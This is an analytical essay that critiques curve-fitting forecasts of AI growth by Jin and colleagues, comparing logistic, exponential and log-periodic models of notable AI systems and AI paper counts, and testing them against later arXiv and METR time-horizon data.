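| All systems | 168.55 | 168.88 | 371.08 | 443.68 |
| Academia | 86.80 | 156.55 | 235.16 | 242.02 |
| Industry | 115.63 | 120.41 | 242.46 | 426.72 |
| Collaboration | 8.72 | 14.90 | 62.01 | 372.67 |

A polynomial had the worst fit to the counts of all systems and of academic systems, but it beat the exponential on the other two series. For all systems, the typical error is about 4 systems for the multi-logistic model, 21 for a single logistic curve and 40 for the exponential.

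The three waves for all systems have midpoints at 1957, 1993 and 2024.5, and ceilings of 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. Added together, they give a running total that rises from 771 systems in 2023 to about 1,700 in 2040, then levels off at 1,743. On this fit, slightly more notable systems would appear in those 17 years than in the previous 73.

Jin and colleagues fitted a single logistic curve to the paper counts, reasoning that nearly all the papers since 2008 belong to the third wave. The curve has its midpoint at 2024.9 and a ceiling of about 389,000 papers, and its value for 2023 is about 137,000. They conclude that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the present wave will fade around 2035–2040 unless the underlying theory has a breakthrough.

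Those dates depend on how the end of a wave is defined. Each wave has a spread σ = πw/√3 and counts as finished 2σ after its midpoint, when a logistic curve has reached 97% of its ceiling and yearly additions have fallen to about a tenth of their peak. This rule gives 2040 for all systems, 2037 for academic systems, and 2033 for systems from industry and from collaborations. For papers, it gives 2036 overall and 2030 for those on computer vision and on language.

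### Why one exponential fits badly

Jin and colleagues write that the exponential's poor scores "strongly refute" the view that AI will keep growing exponentially. But an exponential can fit badly because growth slowed down or because it sped up, and the scores can't be used to tell which happened. Their three-wave curve can, because it differs from the data by only a few systems. The table shows how fast that curve rises.

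| Period | Total at the start | Total at the end | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 12 | 18 | 3.6% |
| 1970–1980 | 18 | 24 | 3.2% |
| 1980–1990 | 24 | 41 | 5.3% |
| 1990–2000 | 41 | 66 | 5.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 66 | 130 | 6.9% |
| 2010–2020 | 130 | 515 | 14.8% |
| 2020–2023 | 515 | 771 | 14.4% |

The growth rate roughly quadrupled between the 1960s and the 2010s. A single exponential has a constant growth rate, so it fails to fit this record mainly because growth accelerated. The evidence of a slowdown comes only from the last few years, when growth on the fitted curve fell from about 16% in 2018 to 13.5% in 2023. The model's predictions about the third wave's ceiling depend entirely on that small change, and even accurate early data are a poor guide to a ceiling.

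The study therefore weakens the claim that the number of notable AI systems has grown at one constant percentage rate since 1950. Hardly anyone seems to have made that claim, and Kurzweil, whom Jin and colleagues cite, instead described faster-than-exponential growth. If the count measures AI progress, a growth rate that rises from 3% to 15% is not evidence against his view.

The exponential was also at a disadvantage, because it seems to have been fitted with one of its usual two parameters fixed in advance. The AIC and the reduced chi-square both depend on the number of free parameters, so the number in each model can be inferred from the printed scores. The scores are consistent with nine for the three-wave model, three for the single logistic and one for the exponential.

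Freeing the exponential's fixed parameter would not have closed the gap with the three-wave model. If both curves start from zero, the exponential's squared error can't be smaller than the single logistic's. For all systems, the best possible AIC for a two-parameter exponential is therefore about 369, which is 200 points worse than three waves but 2 points better than the single logistic. Its true score could be anywhere between 369 and the printed 443.68, so the comparison between one exponential and one logistic is less decisive than it appears in the table.

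The exponential also had a lower percentage error than the single logistic on all systems, 35% compared with 50%. It fit the small early totals better and the large recent ones worse, and least squares gives more weight to the large ones. On academic systems, the two curves scored similarly on all four measures.

None of this favors the single exponential over the three-wave model, which follows the whole record closely, including the slow growth of the 1970s, with a percentage error of 3.4%. AI has gone through booms and slumps, and Jin and colleagues are right that a model of its history should include them.

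### A curve with a critical date

The log-periodic power law, the runner-up on all systems, comes from physics and is best known as a model of financial bubbles. It is built around a finite critical date, and *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* calls it the "Log-Periodic Power Law Singularity" model.

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, write the formula as

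y = A + B(tc − t)^β + C(tc − t)^β × cos(ω ln(tc − t) + φ)

where tc is the critical date. The first two terms are a power law in the time remaining until tc. With β = −1 and A = 0, they reduce to B/(tc − t), the simple hyperbola. Whenever β is negative, y becomes infinite at tc. If β is between 0 and 1, y stays finite and only its rate of growth becomes infinite.

The last term adds a wave that speeds up as the critical date approaches. Its cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, so each cycle is shorter than the one before by a constant factor, exp(2π/ω). If that factor is 2 and the critical date is 2040, a peak in 1960 is followed by peaks in 2000, 2020 and 2030. Schmidhuber's list of turning points has the same spacing.

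Johansen and Sornette fitted this formula to world population from the year 0 to 1998. The best fit had an exponent of −1.4 and a critical date of 2056. After repeating the fit with data points added or removed, they settled on 2052, give or take ten years. They took the date as a sign of an abrupt change of regime rather than an infinite population, and thought the change might already have begun when population growth peaked in 1970. In finance, *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2011) defines the critical date as the end of the bubble and the most probable time for a crash.

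For the count of all AI systems, the log-periodic formula's AIC is only 0.33 higher than the three-wave model's, which is a tie by the usual rule. Both have typical errors of a little under 4 systems. The three-wave model must level off, while the log-periodic formula has a critical date at which growth can become infinitely fast, yet they describe 1950–2023 almost equally well by these measures. This undermines the argument that there will be no singularity because the three-wave model fits well. Jin and colleagues don't discuss this close result.

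The tie isn't evidence that a singularity is coming, though. They report neither the critical date nor the exponent β, so we can't tell what the fitted curve does next. They cite the version in *Log-periodic self-similarity*, by Drożdż, Grümmer and colleagues, which measures time as the distance from the critical date in either direction, so the critical date could even lie in the past.

A flexible wave can also follow ups and downs unrelated to a critical date. Drożdż and colleagues say that theory doesn't determine the wave's shape, and they use the cosine mainly as a guide for the eye. They add that fitting it strictly is typically not the best procedure.

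The log-periodic formula does worse on the other measures and series. Its average percentage error on all systems is 15%, more than four times that of the three waves, because it misses more of the small early totals. Its AIC is higher by 5 points on industry, 6 on collaborations and 70 on academia.

Some of these scores are wrong. For collaborations, the log-periodic formula has the same R-squared as the two-wave model, 0.9993, but a reduced chi-square nine times as high, which is impossible on the same data with so few parameters. For academia, the formula's reduced chi-square implies an AIC of about 125, not the printed 156.55, if all seven parameters were free. Even 125 would be much worse than the three-wave model's AIC. For the all-systems data, the same calculation gives 170.8, which would widen the gap from 0.33 to about 2.3.

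Poor scores can also mean that the program didn't find the formula's best fit. *Note on log-periodic description of 2008 financial crash* (2010) says that minimising the errors over all seven parameters is not easy, and it uses a preliminary fit to avoid false solutions. Johansen and Sornette found two solutions for the same population figures, with critical dates of 2056 and 2079.

Filimonov and Sornette reduced this problem by rewriting the wave as a cosine plus a sine, each with its own coefficient. Once tc, β and ω have values, a linear calculation gives the remaining four parameters, so the program has to search over only three. Jin and colleagues don't mention using this method. A better search might have improved the log-periodic score, particularly on academic systems.

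They didn't try a plain hyperbola, the simplest curve with a finite critical date. It would probably have fit the count of all systems poorly, because a hyperbola's percentage growth keeps rising until the critical date, whereas growth on their fitted curve stopped rising around 2018. The log-periodic formula can fit this pause because its wave can slow growth for a time. Still, a plain hyperbola would have represented the strong feedback argument more fairly than an exponential.

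### The parts and the whole

Every system in the study's three categories is also in the total, so the fits should roughly add up. By 2023 they do.

| Series | Fitted total in 2023 | Final ceiling | Midpoint of the last wave | Added per year by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 261 | 346 | 2017.6 | 5 |
| Industry | 331 | 620 | 2022.8 | 14 |
| Collaboration | 175 | 289 | 2021.7 | 6 |
| Sum of the three | 768 | 1,255 | – | 25 |
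| All systems, fitted as one series | 771 | 1,743 | 2024.5 | 65 |

The three categories account for 768 of the 771 systems in 2023, so only three could belong to any other category. But the ceilings fitted to the categories add up to 1,255, compared with 1,743 for the fit to the total. By 2030, the fit to the total projects more than two and a half times as many new systems per year as the three separate fits combined.

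The midpoints conflict as well. Industry has the latest midpoint of the three categories, near the end of 2022. After that, yearly additions fall in all three, so their sum must fall too, but the curve fitted to the total has yearly additions rising until mid-2024. Both sets of curves fit the past data very well, but they differ on whether AI development had already peaked by the end of the data.

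The fits to paper counts have a similar gap. The ceilings for the eight fields add up to about 274,000 papers, while the ceiling for all papers is 389,000. This comparison is less conclusive because Jin and colleagues don't say whether the total includes papers outside the eight fields. In 2023, the eight fitted curves add up to about 124,000 papers, compared with 137,000 for the total, so other fields may account for the remaining 13,000 or so.

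If so, those other fields would have to grow to about 115,000 papers for both sets of ceilings to be right. That is almost a ninefold increase, while the eight named fields together would slightly more than double. This is possible, but the study gives no evidence that unnamed fields will soon dominate AI research. More likely, the data are insufficient to determine the ceilings.

Some of the fits for single fields give surprising results. The curve for papers on computation and language, the arXiv category that covers much of the work on language models, has its midpoint in 2022 and a ceiling of about 34,000 papers in total. On this curve, the number of new papers peaks at about 4,000 a year in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and falls to about 400 a year by 2030.

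#### Margins of error

The study's graphs show 95% confidence intervals around the forecasts, but the formula behind them is one for straight lines. In a simple linear regression, the standard error of a predicted average is

S = √(σ² × [1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xi − x̄)²])

where σ² is the variance of the errors, n the number of data points, and x̄ their average date. The uncertainty comes from the height and slope of the line, and it grows slowly as x moves away from the middle of the data. Jin and colleagues use this formula with Σxi² in the denominator, which makes it grow even more slowly if x is the calendar year.

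The forecast for all systems in 2040 is about 1,700. With an error variance of 14.46 and 60 data points, the 95% interval extends about 1 to 3 systems on either side, depending on how one reads the denominator. Adding up the three separate fits gives about 1,250 for the same year, so splitting the data into categories lowers the forecast by about 450.

A suitable interval would have to reflect uncertainty in every wave's ceiling, midpoint and width, as well as the related errors in running totals. The method Castro and colleagues used for COVID-19 in Spain, which kept the full range of parameter values compatible with the data, would be a better starting point.

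#### Two datasets that end in the same year

Jin and colleagues present the paper counts as a cross-validation of the result from the system counts. In statistics, cross-validation usually means fitting a model to part of a dataset and testing it on the rest. They instead fitted a similar model to a second dataset and compared the dates. They don't report fit scores for the eight fields or the total, or try any other curve on them. They also don't test any forecast against data left out of the fit.

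The S-curves fitted to the two datasets have midpoints of 2024.5 and 2024.9, but these could easily agree just because both datasets are growing counts that end in 2023. A midpoint fitted to early data tends to fall close to the date of the forecast, wherever the true midpoint is. The researchers could have tested for this by cutting both datasets off at 2015 and refitting the curves. If the midpoints had stayed near 2024, their agreement would be much stronger evidence that they were right.

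The field-by-field midpoints are also less consistent than the totals. They run from 2018.9 for data structures and algorithms to 2027 for human-computer interaction.

### Room for a fourth wave

The second wave's ceiling is about four times the first's, and the third's is 26 times the second's. The midpoints of the first two waves are 36 years apart, and those of the last two are 31 years apart. This fits Kurzweil's theory, which requires successive waves to be larger and closer together for growth to be faster than exponential, but three waves are too few to establish a pattern.

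The fitted waves don't match the booms neatly, either. Histories of AI usually date the second slump to the late 1980s and early 1990s, but the second wave for all systems rises fastest in 1993. For industry, the second wave is so wide that, by the study's rule, it ends in 2046, 13 years after the third. Jin and colleagues take the second wave's length as a sign that its ideas, such as convolutional neural networks, connected the early field to deep learning, the approach behind today's AI. The algorithm may instead have used a wide curve to fit slow growth between the other waves.

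The model can't predict a fourth wave. Someone in 2000 who knew the first two waves exactly as the study fits them, and assumed no more would come, would have forecast a ceiling of 79 systems. The total reached almost ten times that by 2023. In 2000, the third wave had contributed only about 6 of the 66 existing systems.

A large fourth wave could be just as hard to see today. If it had a ceiling of 10,000 systems, a midpoint in 2050 and a width of three years, it would have added about one system by 2023. That is well within the model's typical error, so including the wave would barely change the fit to past data, but it would raise the final ceiling from 1,743 to about 11,700 systems.

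Jin and colleagues describe their outlook as short-term pessimism and long-term optimism. They expect new breakthroughs to start another wave before the third runs out, as happened with the previous two. Their forecast of a decline applies only if no breakthrough comes. So the claim that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future depends on a judgement about how soon the next breakthrough will arrive and how much it will change, and the fitted curves don't show either.

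They doubt an early breakthrough mostly for technical reasons. They argue that large language models extend existing deep learning methods without a theoretical advance, make things up, use a lot of computing power, and summarise data without understanding the physical world. These arguments are about AI as it stood when they wrote, and they don't depend on the curves.

The last two datasets are meant to show that the third wave will run short of resources. Jin and colleagues fitted logistic curves to the number of internet users and to transistors per GPU, and both curves approach saturation after 2035. The number of internet users can't exceed the number of people, so it has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the fit. This makes the internet curve the best-founded of the study's S-curves, but it doesn't measure the supply of training data very well, since existing users keep producing new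 text, images and video.

Transistors per GPU have no such independent ceiling. The count also leaves out the number of GPUs, and a company can get more computing power by buying more of them. A shortage of data or computing power would be a better reason to expect a slowdown than the shape of the curve for AI systems, but establishing a shortage would require measuring the supply of each directly.

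They plan to update the model's parameters with new data every year, which would be a useful test of the forecast. If the third wave peaked around 2024, the fitted midpoint should stay there with each update, and the number of new systems and papers should start to fall.

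## What later counts show, and what counts measure

Jin and colleagues' data end in 2023, so counts from later years can test their curves. The test needs yearly counts rather than running totals. A logistic curve rises fastest at its midpoint, at a rate of L/(4w), where L is the ceiling and w is the width. Their curve for papers has a ceiling of 388,933 and a width of 3.09 years, so its growth peaks at 388,933/12.36, or about 31,500 new papers a year. Growth in the third wave of notable systems peaks at 1,665/17.32, or about 96 new systems a year.

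Each forecast is the curve's total for one year minus its total for the previous year. Only the 2023 row overlaps with the data used to fit the curve.

| Year | New AI papers | Change on the year before | New notable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 27,200 | +15% | 91 |
| 2024 | 29,900 | +10% | 95 |
| 2025 | 31,300 | +5% | 96 |
| 2026 | 31,100 | −1% | 95 |
| 2027 | 29,300 | −6% | 91 |

### Papers since 2023

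Jin and colleagues' count can't be matched exactly, because they don't say which arXiv categories they counted or whether they included cross-lists, which are papers filed under one subject and also listed under another. arXiv's own figures for computer science cover much more than AI, but they can still be used to test the forecast by working out how AI's share of the field would have had to change for it to be right.

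*Article statistics for 2022* lists 70,084 new computer science articles, and *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823. The table compares these totals and the 2019 total with the fitted curve.

| Year | New AI papers on the fitted curve | All new computer science articles | AI's implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12,600 | 47,408 | 27% |
| 2022 | 23,600 | 70,084 | 34% |
| 2025 | 31,300 | 136,823 | 23% |

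The number of computer science papers nearly doubled in three years, while the curve predicts that AI papers rose by only a third. If the forecast were right, AI's share of computer science papers would have fallen by a third after years of rising. With cross-listed papers included in the computer science totals, the implied fall is similar, from 29% to 21%.

AI's share is very unlikely to have fallen, because BBVA Research, the research arm of a Spanish bank, says AI drove most of the growth in computer science preprints. It also puts AI at about 70% of those preprints, but its definition of AI must be much wider than Jin and colleagues', so that figure can't be compared directly with the shares in the table. If AI's share had merely stayed at 34%, about 46,000 AI papers would have appeared in 2025, nearly 50% more than the curve forecast.

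There is less evidence for 2024. A chart by TextQuery shows about 244,000 arXiv papers across all subjects, roughly 16% more than in 2023. The curve predicts 10% growth in AI papers that year, so the forecast was probably already slightly too low.

The gap widened in 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 in September 2024. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports 270,685 submissions from January to September 2026, 30% more than in the same months of 2025. These figures cover every subject on arXiv and count papers received rather than papers posted.

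The growth was fastest in AI. The Insider (2026) reports that submissions to cs.AI, arXiv's section for artificial intelligence, grew more than sixfold in two years, while those to other sections doubled. The figure for other sections must be slightly too high, since arXiv's total, including cs.AI, grew 1.96 times. Still, the forecast was that the number of AI papers would stop growing in 2026, and no plausible way of counting them would show that. The eight fields that Jin and colleagues fitted separately don't include cs.AI, so forecasts for those fields would have missed the fastest growth.

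### Notable systems since 2023

The systems forecast, by contrast, may have been too high. Jin and colleagues took their counts from Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's database of notable models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used the same database and counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe, for a total of 58, compared with a forecast of 95. At face value, the yearly number of notable systems fell much sooner than the S-curve implied.

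However, the 58 is an early count, and early counts tend to be low. A model can qualify as notable by collecting more than 1,000 citations, which usually takes years, or by turning out to be historically important. The compilers therefore keep adding models to past years, and the most recent years are always the least complete.

Suppose 100 systems from each year will eventually qualify, but the compilers have so far found only 90 from three years ago, 80 from two years ago and 60 from last year. The real pace is constant, but the yearly count seems to have passed its peak. A logistic curve fitted to the running total would therefore level off.

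This could have affected the original fit, whose only sign of a slowdown is the fall in growth from about 16% in 2018 to 13.5% in 2023. Growth in 2023 would also have been 16% if the earlier years were complete and the compilers had yet to add 17 systems to the 91 the curve gives for 2023. That is a small number of additions for a list that depends on later citations.

arXiv revises its past counts too, but by less. A copy of its *Computer Science* statistics from 2024 gives 46,514 articles for 2019, while a copy from 2026 gives 47,408, a difference of 2%.

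Even a complete list of systems could shrink while AI improved. Training a leading model has become so expensive that a company may build one large system, which counts as a single entry, instead of several small ones. Companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training data. GPT-4 still went on the list because the public could use it, but a model that a company uses only for its own research may never appear.

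### An earlier forecast of saturation

Earlier forecasters also expected the growth of science to level off. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that scientific output had grown exponentially for about three centuries, doubling every 10 to 15 years. He argued that this was the early part of a logistic curve and that growth would have to slow, because science would eventually need more people and money than society had. He thought science had probably passed the curve's midpoint in the 1940s or 1950s.

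Price had a better reason than the shape of a curve to expect a ceiling, since scientists can't outnumber people. But nearly sixty years later, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021) found no levelling-off in publication counts from four large databases. Over the whole history of modern science, output grew by 4.1% a year and doubled every 17.3 years. Four or five successive periods, each with its own exponential rate, described the growth best, and the changes between them coincided with events such as industrialisation and the Second World War. Price may still be right about a ceiling, but he dated the midpoint far too early.

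The yearly number of new computer science articles on arXiv has also grown at varying rates without reaching a ceiling. *Article statistics for 2013* lists 13,659 new articles. The yearly number grew by about 23% a year from then until 2019, slowed to 14% a year between 2019 and 2022, and then sped up to 25% a year between 2022 and 2025. Someone who fitted a logistic curve in 2022 could easily have taken the slower years for the approach to a peak.

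The number of AI papers had been growing faster than that of computer science papers as a whole. Krenn and colleagues (2023) found that the number of AI papers posted to arXiv each month was doubling roughly every 23 months. At that rate, the yearly number would have almost tripled between 2022 and 2025. The estimate covers the years before language models were widely used for writing, so it is a useful baseline for later counts.

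### Papers that machines help to write

Authors can now write papers faster. Boboris names AI tools as one cause of the rise in submissions and says that submissions per author have risen sharply across repositories. Before these tools, there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could write, and arXiv's moderators used it to spot people who were submitting too many. She says that limit is now "up for debate".

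Kusumegi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) estimated how much language models increase researchers' output. They used the wording of abstracts on three preprint servers to identify authors who had probably begun to use language models, and compared their output with that of similar authors who had not. On arXiv, the users posted about a third more papers. Authors who take up new tools may already be more ambitious, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference.

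An increase of that size could explain much of the failed forecast for 2025. If every AI researcher had adopted language models by then and written a third more papers as a result, the 46,000 papers implied by a constant share would have been about 35,000 without the tools, not far above the 31,300 on the curve. This estimate is generous because not everyone had adopted the tools, and AI's share of computer science probably rose. The tools also can't explain a sixfold increase in cs.AI unless they now raise output far more than they did in the period that Kusumegi and colleagues studied. They may well do so, since AI agents can now draft entire papers.

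Jin and colleagues could therefore reply that their curve was right about research and that the extra papers are padding, which may be partly true. But they used the paper count to measure AI development. If the count no longer measures that, it can't confirm their forecast either, and they would need another measure for the yearly updates they planned.

Evidence suggests that much of the increase is padding. The Insider reports that arXiv's moderators are seeing more thin papers on narrow topics, more studies split into several papers, and more dense machine-written text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submits many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. Kusumegi and colleagues found that polished writing has also become a poor guide to quality. More complex prose was associated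 with a better chance of publication in papers written without language models, but with a worse chance in papers written with them.

Not all machine-written papers are padding. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models. If the proofs are correct, they show a large advance in what AI can do, but a count of AI papers would not include them because their subject is mathematics. A list of notable systems would gain at most one entry, for the model that wrote them.

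### Rules, keywords and dates

The surge in submissions has led arXiv to change its rules, and those changes affect the counts. At the end of October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. New computer science articles fell from 13,732 in October to 11,386 in November, a drop of 17%, compared with 4% between the same months in 2019. The rule probably accounts for some of the difference, but conference deadlines also move papers from one month to another, so the monthly figures can't show how much.

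In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit machine-written text without checking it. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that a single violation, such as a made-up reference or a chatbot's comment left in the manuscript, is enough for a ban. After the ban, a journal or conference must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit only two papers a month. At that rate, one person would need 30 years to upload OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The limit could have made submissions level off suddenly for reasons unrelated to AI research, but so far it hasn't. arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One likely reason is that a paper counts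 only against the author who uploads it, so a team of five can still submit ten papers a month.

Moderators' time could also limit how many papers are posted. According to Xataka, 150 to 300 volunteers moderate about 1,300 submissions a day. If papers arrive faster than they can check them, a backlog will build up and the number posted each month will level off. A logistic curve might fit the number of posted papers very well, but its ceiling would reflect how much time the moderators have.

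Keyword counts have a different weakness, because researchers change their vocabulary. Jin and colleagues' first comparison used papers with "large language model" in the title or abstract. The blog Shape of Code (2026) estimates that 70% of new software engineering papers on arXiv are related to large language models, yet the full phrase seems to have peaked in those papers' titles at the end of 2024. Once a technology is well known, authors may use an abbreviation or a product name, or leave it out of the title. The keyword count then follows an S-curve while research keeps growing.

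The choice of date can create a false surge. The mathematician Peter Woit searched arXiv for papers in theoretical high-energy physics and found 1,137 for January 2026, up 73% from 659 a year earlier. He suspected that AI agents were writing the papers. A reader then pointed out that the search might be using the date of each paper's latest revision. By date of first submission, the count rose 13%, from 544 to 617. Woit (2026) published the correction above his original figures in *Looks Like it is Happening…*.

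The error arises because authors often revise a paper within months of posting it. If a search uses the latest revision date, a paper from November that was revised in January is counted in January. This shifts papers into recent months, so the series rises steeply at the end. Late additions to a list of notable systems have the opposite effect. Both distortions are greatest in the latest data, which most affect whether a curve seems to be levelling off or accelerating.

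### What a surge or a slowdown would show

If a levelling paper count were good evidence against a singularity, an accelerating one should be evidence for it. Between September 2016 and September 2024, arXiv's monthly submissions took about 7.6 years to double. They then doubled again in about two years. A hyperbola drawn through the last two September figures reaches infinity in October 2028. That date is not a credible forecast, because two points can't establish a growth law. But both it and the forecast of a decline assume that the number of papers represents the state of the technology.

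Paper counts are a rough measure of research effort, since a field with twice as many papers probably has more people and money in it. BBVA Research uses paper counts as a monthly indicator of research activity and reports that they correlate highly with patents. This is weak evidence, because both series are rising and rising series tend to correlate. Research effort can also double while the rate of progress stays the same, as happened in chip-making.

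The link between papers and effort is also weakening now. The number of papers is the number of authors submitting them times the average number each submits. When the number of authors grows, more people are doing research. Papers per author used to be limited by working hours, but a rise may now mean only that writing takes less time. arXiv's totals combine the two factors, which need to be separated before the totals can be used to measure effort.

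A surge that comes from more papers per author shows that machines can do part of a researcher's job. It supports the case for an intelligence explosion only if that part produces better AI. If the additional papers contain useful findings, research effort has grown without more researchers, which is the feedback Good's argument depends on. If they are mostly thin or repetitive, they may slow research down by taking up moderators' and reviewers' time. To find out, experts could read random samples of papers from before and after the surge, with the dates removed, and judge how many contain a result worth building on.

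A slowdown in the counts would be just as hard to interpret. If the number of active authors fell while arXiv's rules, its moderators' capacity and companies' publishing habits stayed the same, that would be some evidence that AI research was running out of ideas. Those conditions don't hold at present. Companies could also publish less because their research had become more valuable, in which case the count would fall while progress sped up. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test what AI systems can do.

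## Measured AI capabilities

Most tests of AI systems are scored by the percentage of questions or tasks the system gets right. That percentage can't go above 100, so the scores of improving systems must level off even if progress never slows. A logistic curve fitted to these scores will have a ceiling because the test has a maximum score. Researchers need a measure with no built-in maximum to tell exponential growth from saturation.

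METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI capabilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time skilled people take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. An AI with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. The horizon doesn't depend on how long the AI itself takes.

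### How METR estimates a time horizon

The original study used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a script, take a person about a second. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The longest take up to 30 hours.

METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves. Each AI then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this equation to its successes and failures:

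p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the AI's time horizon, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is again the logistic function. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. This logistic curve relates success to task length at a single moment and does not describe growth over time.

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate are four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If an AI has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, then β is 0.86 (using natural logarithms) and the AI completes 20% of five-hour tasks.

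Under the same equation, a percentage score can mislead because it levels off even while h keeps doubling. If h doubles every seven months, log h rises linearly, and the AI's score on any fixed set of equally long tasks follows an exact logistic curve over time. The table gives these scores for one-hour tasks with β = 0.86.

| Month | Time horizon | One-hour tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 8% |
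| 14 | 15 minutes | 23% |
| 28 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 42 | 4 hours | 77% |
| 56 | 16 hours | 92% |
| 70 | 64 hours | 97% |

The horizon keeps doubling at the same pace, but the last column follows a perfect S-curve with its midpoint in month 28. Someone who saw only that column might conclude that progress had passed its peak.

### The exponential fit

The time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which is the same as fitting an exponential to the horizons themselves. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The R-squared was at least 0.96 on every version of the data and method they tried. If the trend continued, AI systems would reach a horizon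 of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Their Appendix D.1 reports that a straight line through the horizons themselves fitted poorly, as did a hyperbola. The simplest hyperbola, K/(T − t), would fail because the horizon grew about 3,300-fold in a little over six years. The time remaining until T would have to shrink by the same factor over that period, which would put T less than a day after the release of o3. This doesn't rule out gentler hyperbolic growth, with a feedback exponent only slightly above 1.

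With only 11 leading models, Kwa and colleagues thought that curves with more parameters, such as a logistic curve or a double exponential, which would imply acceleration, would probably overfit. Without signs that the trend was levelling off, they considered it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". The appendix reports no logistic fit.

They also saw signs that growth was speeding up. o3's horizon was clearly above the long-run trend line, and growth in 2024 and early 2025 looked faster than the trend since 2019, though they had too few models to rule out noise. On a separate set of programming tasks from public software projects, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. Part of that speed was probably due to the time estimates, which were too low for the easy tasks and so made older models look weaker than they were.

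### An S-curve through the same estimates

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. On this curve, AI progress began to slow after the midpoint on 6 June 2025, five months before the last data point.

They present the result as a correction to METR, which they say dismissed a plateau because its own logistic fit put the midpoint far in the future. They cite Appendix D.1 of METR's 2025 paper, and the abstract of their conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, makes the same claim. But the appendix gives no midpoint. METR declined to calculate one on the grounds that the answer would be unreliable.

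Ge and colleagues also fitted their multiplicative model of base models and reasoning training. The formula is

h = γ1 × b × (1 + γ2 × r)

where b is the quality of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. For models without reasoning training, r is zero. They tried this with b and r as logistic curves, as exponentials, and as splines, which are flexible curves made by joining short pieces. In the logistic version, base models reached their midpoint on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the first reasoning model came out, and reasoning would reach its midpoint on 6 June 2026. The first date suits their account, in which reasoning took over as base models slowed. The second lay four months ahead when they published in February 2026, and more than six months beyond their data, where fitted midpoints are hard to trust.

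They compared all the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps, in minutes, between each curve and METR's estimates.

| Curve | What the fitting procedure matched | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One logistic | Horizons in minutes | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | Successes and failures on tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | Successes and failures on tasks | 512 |
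| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Successes and failures on tasks | 2,875 |

The single logistic has a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but it is the only curve in the table whose parameters were chosen to minimise this score. METR's procedure minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same whether the horizon is two seconds or two hours. Measured in minutes, that miss is 12 minutes on a two-hour horizon and practically nothing on a two-second one.

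Because the logistic curve is fitted in minutes, it can miss the early models with little effect on the total error. METR estimates the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 4 minutes. A curve that put it at zero would add only about 1 to the average squared error over 15 models, whereas on a logarithmic scale the error would be infinite. The fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and only three of the 15 came out after the fitted midpoint.

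The last row of the table shows that the scores mean little. With reasoning's contribution set to zero, the model with two exponentials becomes a single exponential like METR's, so it couldn't have scored worse if both models had been fitted by minimising squared error in minutes. It scored eight times worse because it was fitted to a different target.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that all the fits are in-sample, and that their models have more parameters than METR's. A fairer test would fit the logistic and the exponential on the same scale, either minutes or logarithms. The logistic's third parameter would still give it an advantage.

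The paper's claims vary in strength. They write that their goal "is not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. They call their account an alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal, and consider continued exponential growth plausible. But they also write that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term, and the title, which was a question in the preprint, became a statement of fact in the conference version. The modest claim is correct, and Kwa and colleagues had already said much the same, that data up to 2025 can't exclude a plateau. The stronger claim requires the S-curve to fit the record better than an exponential, and the squared errors don't establish that.

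### Later models

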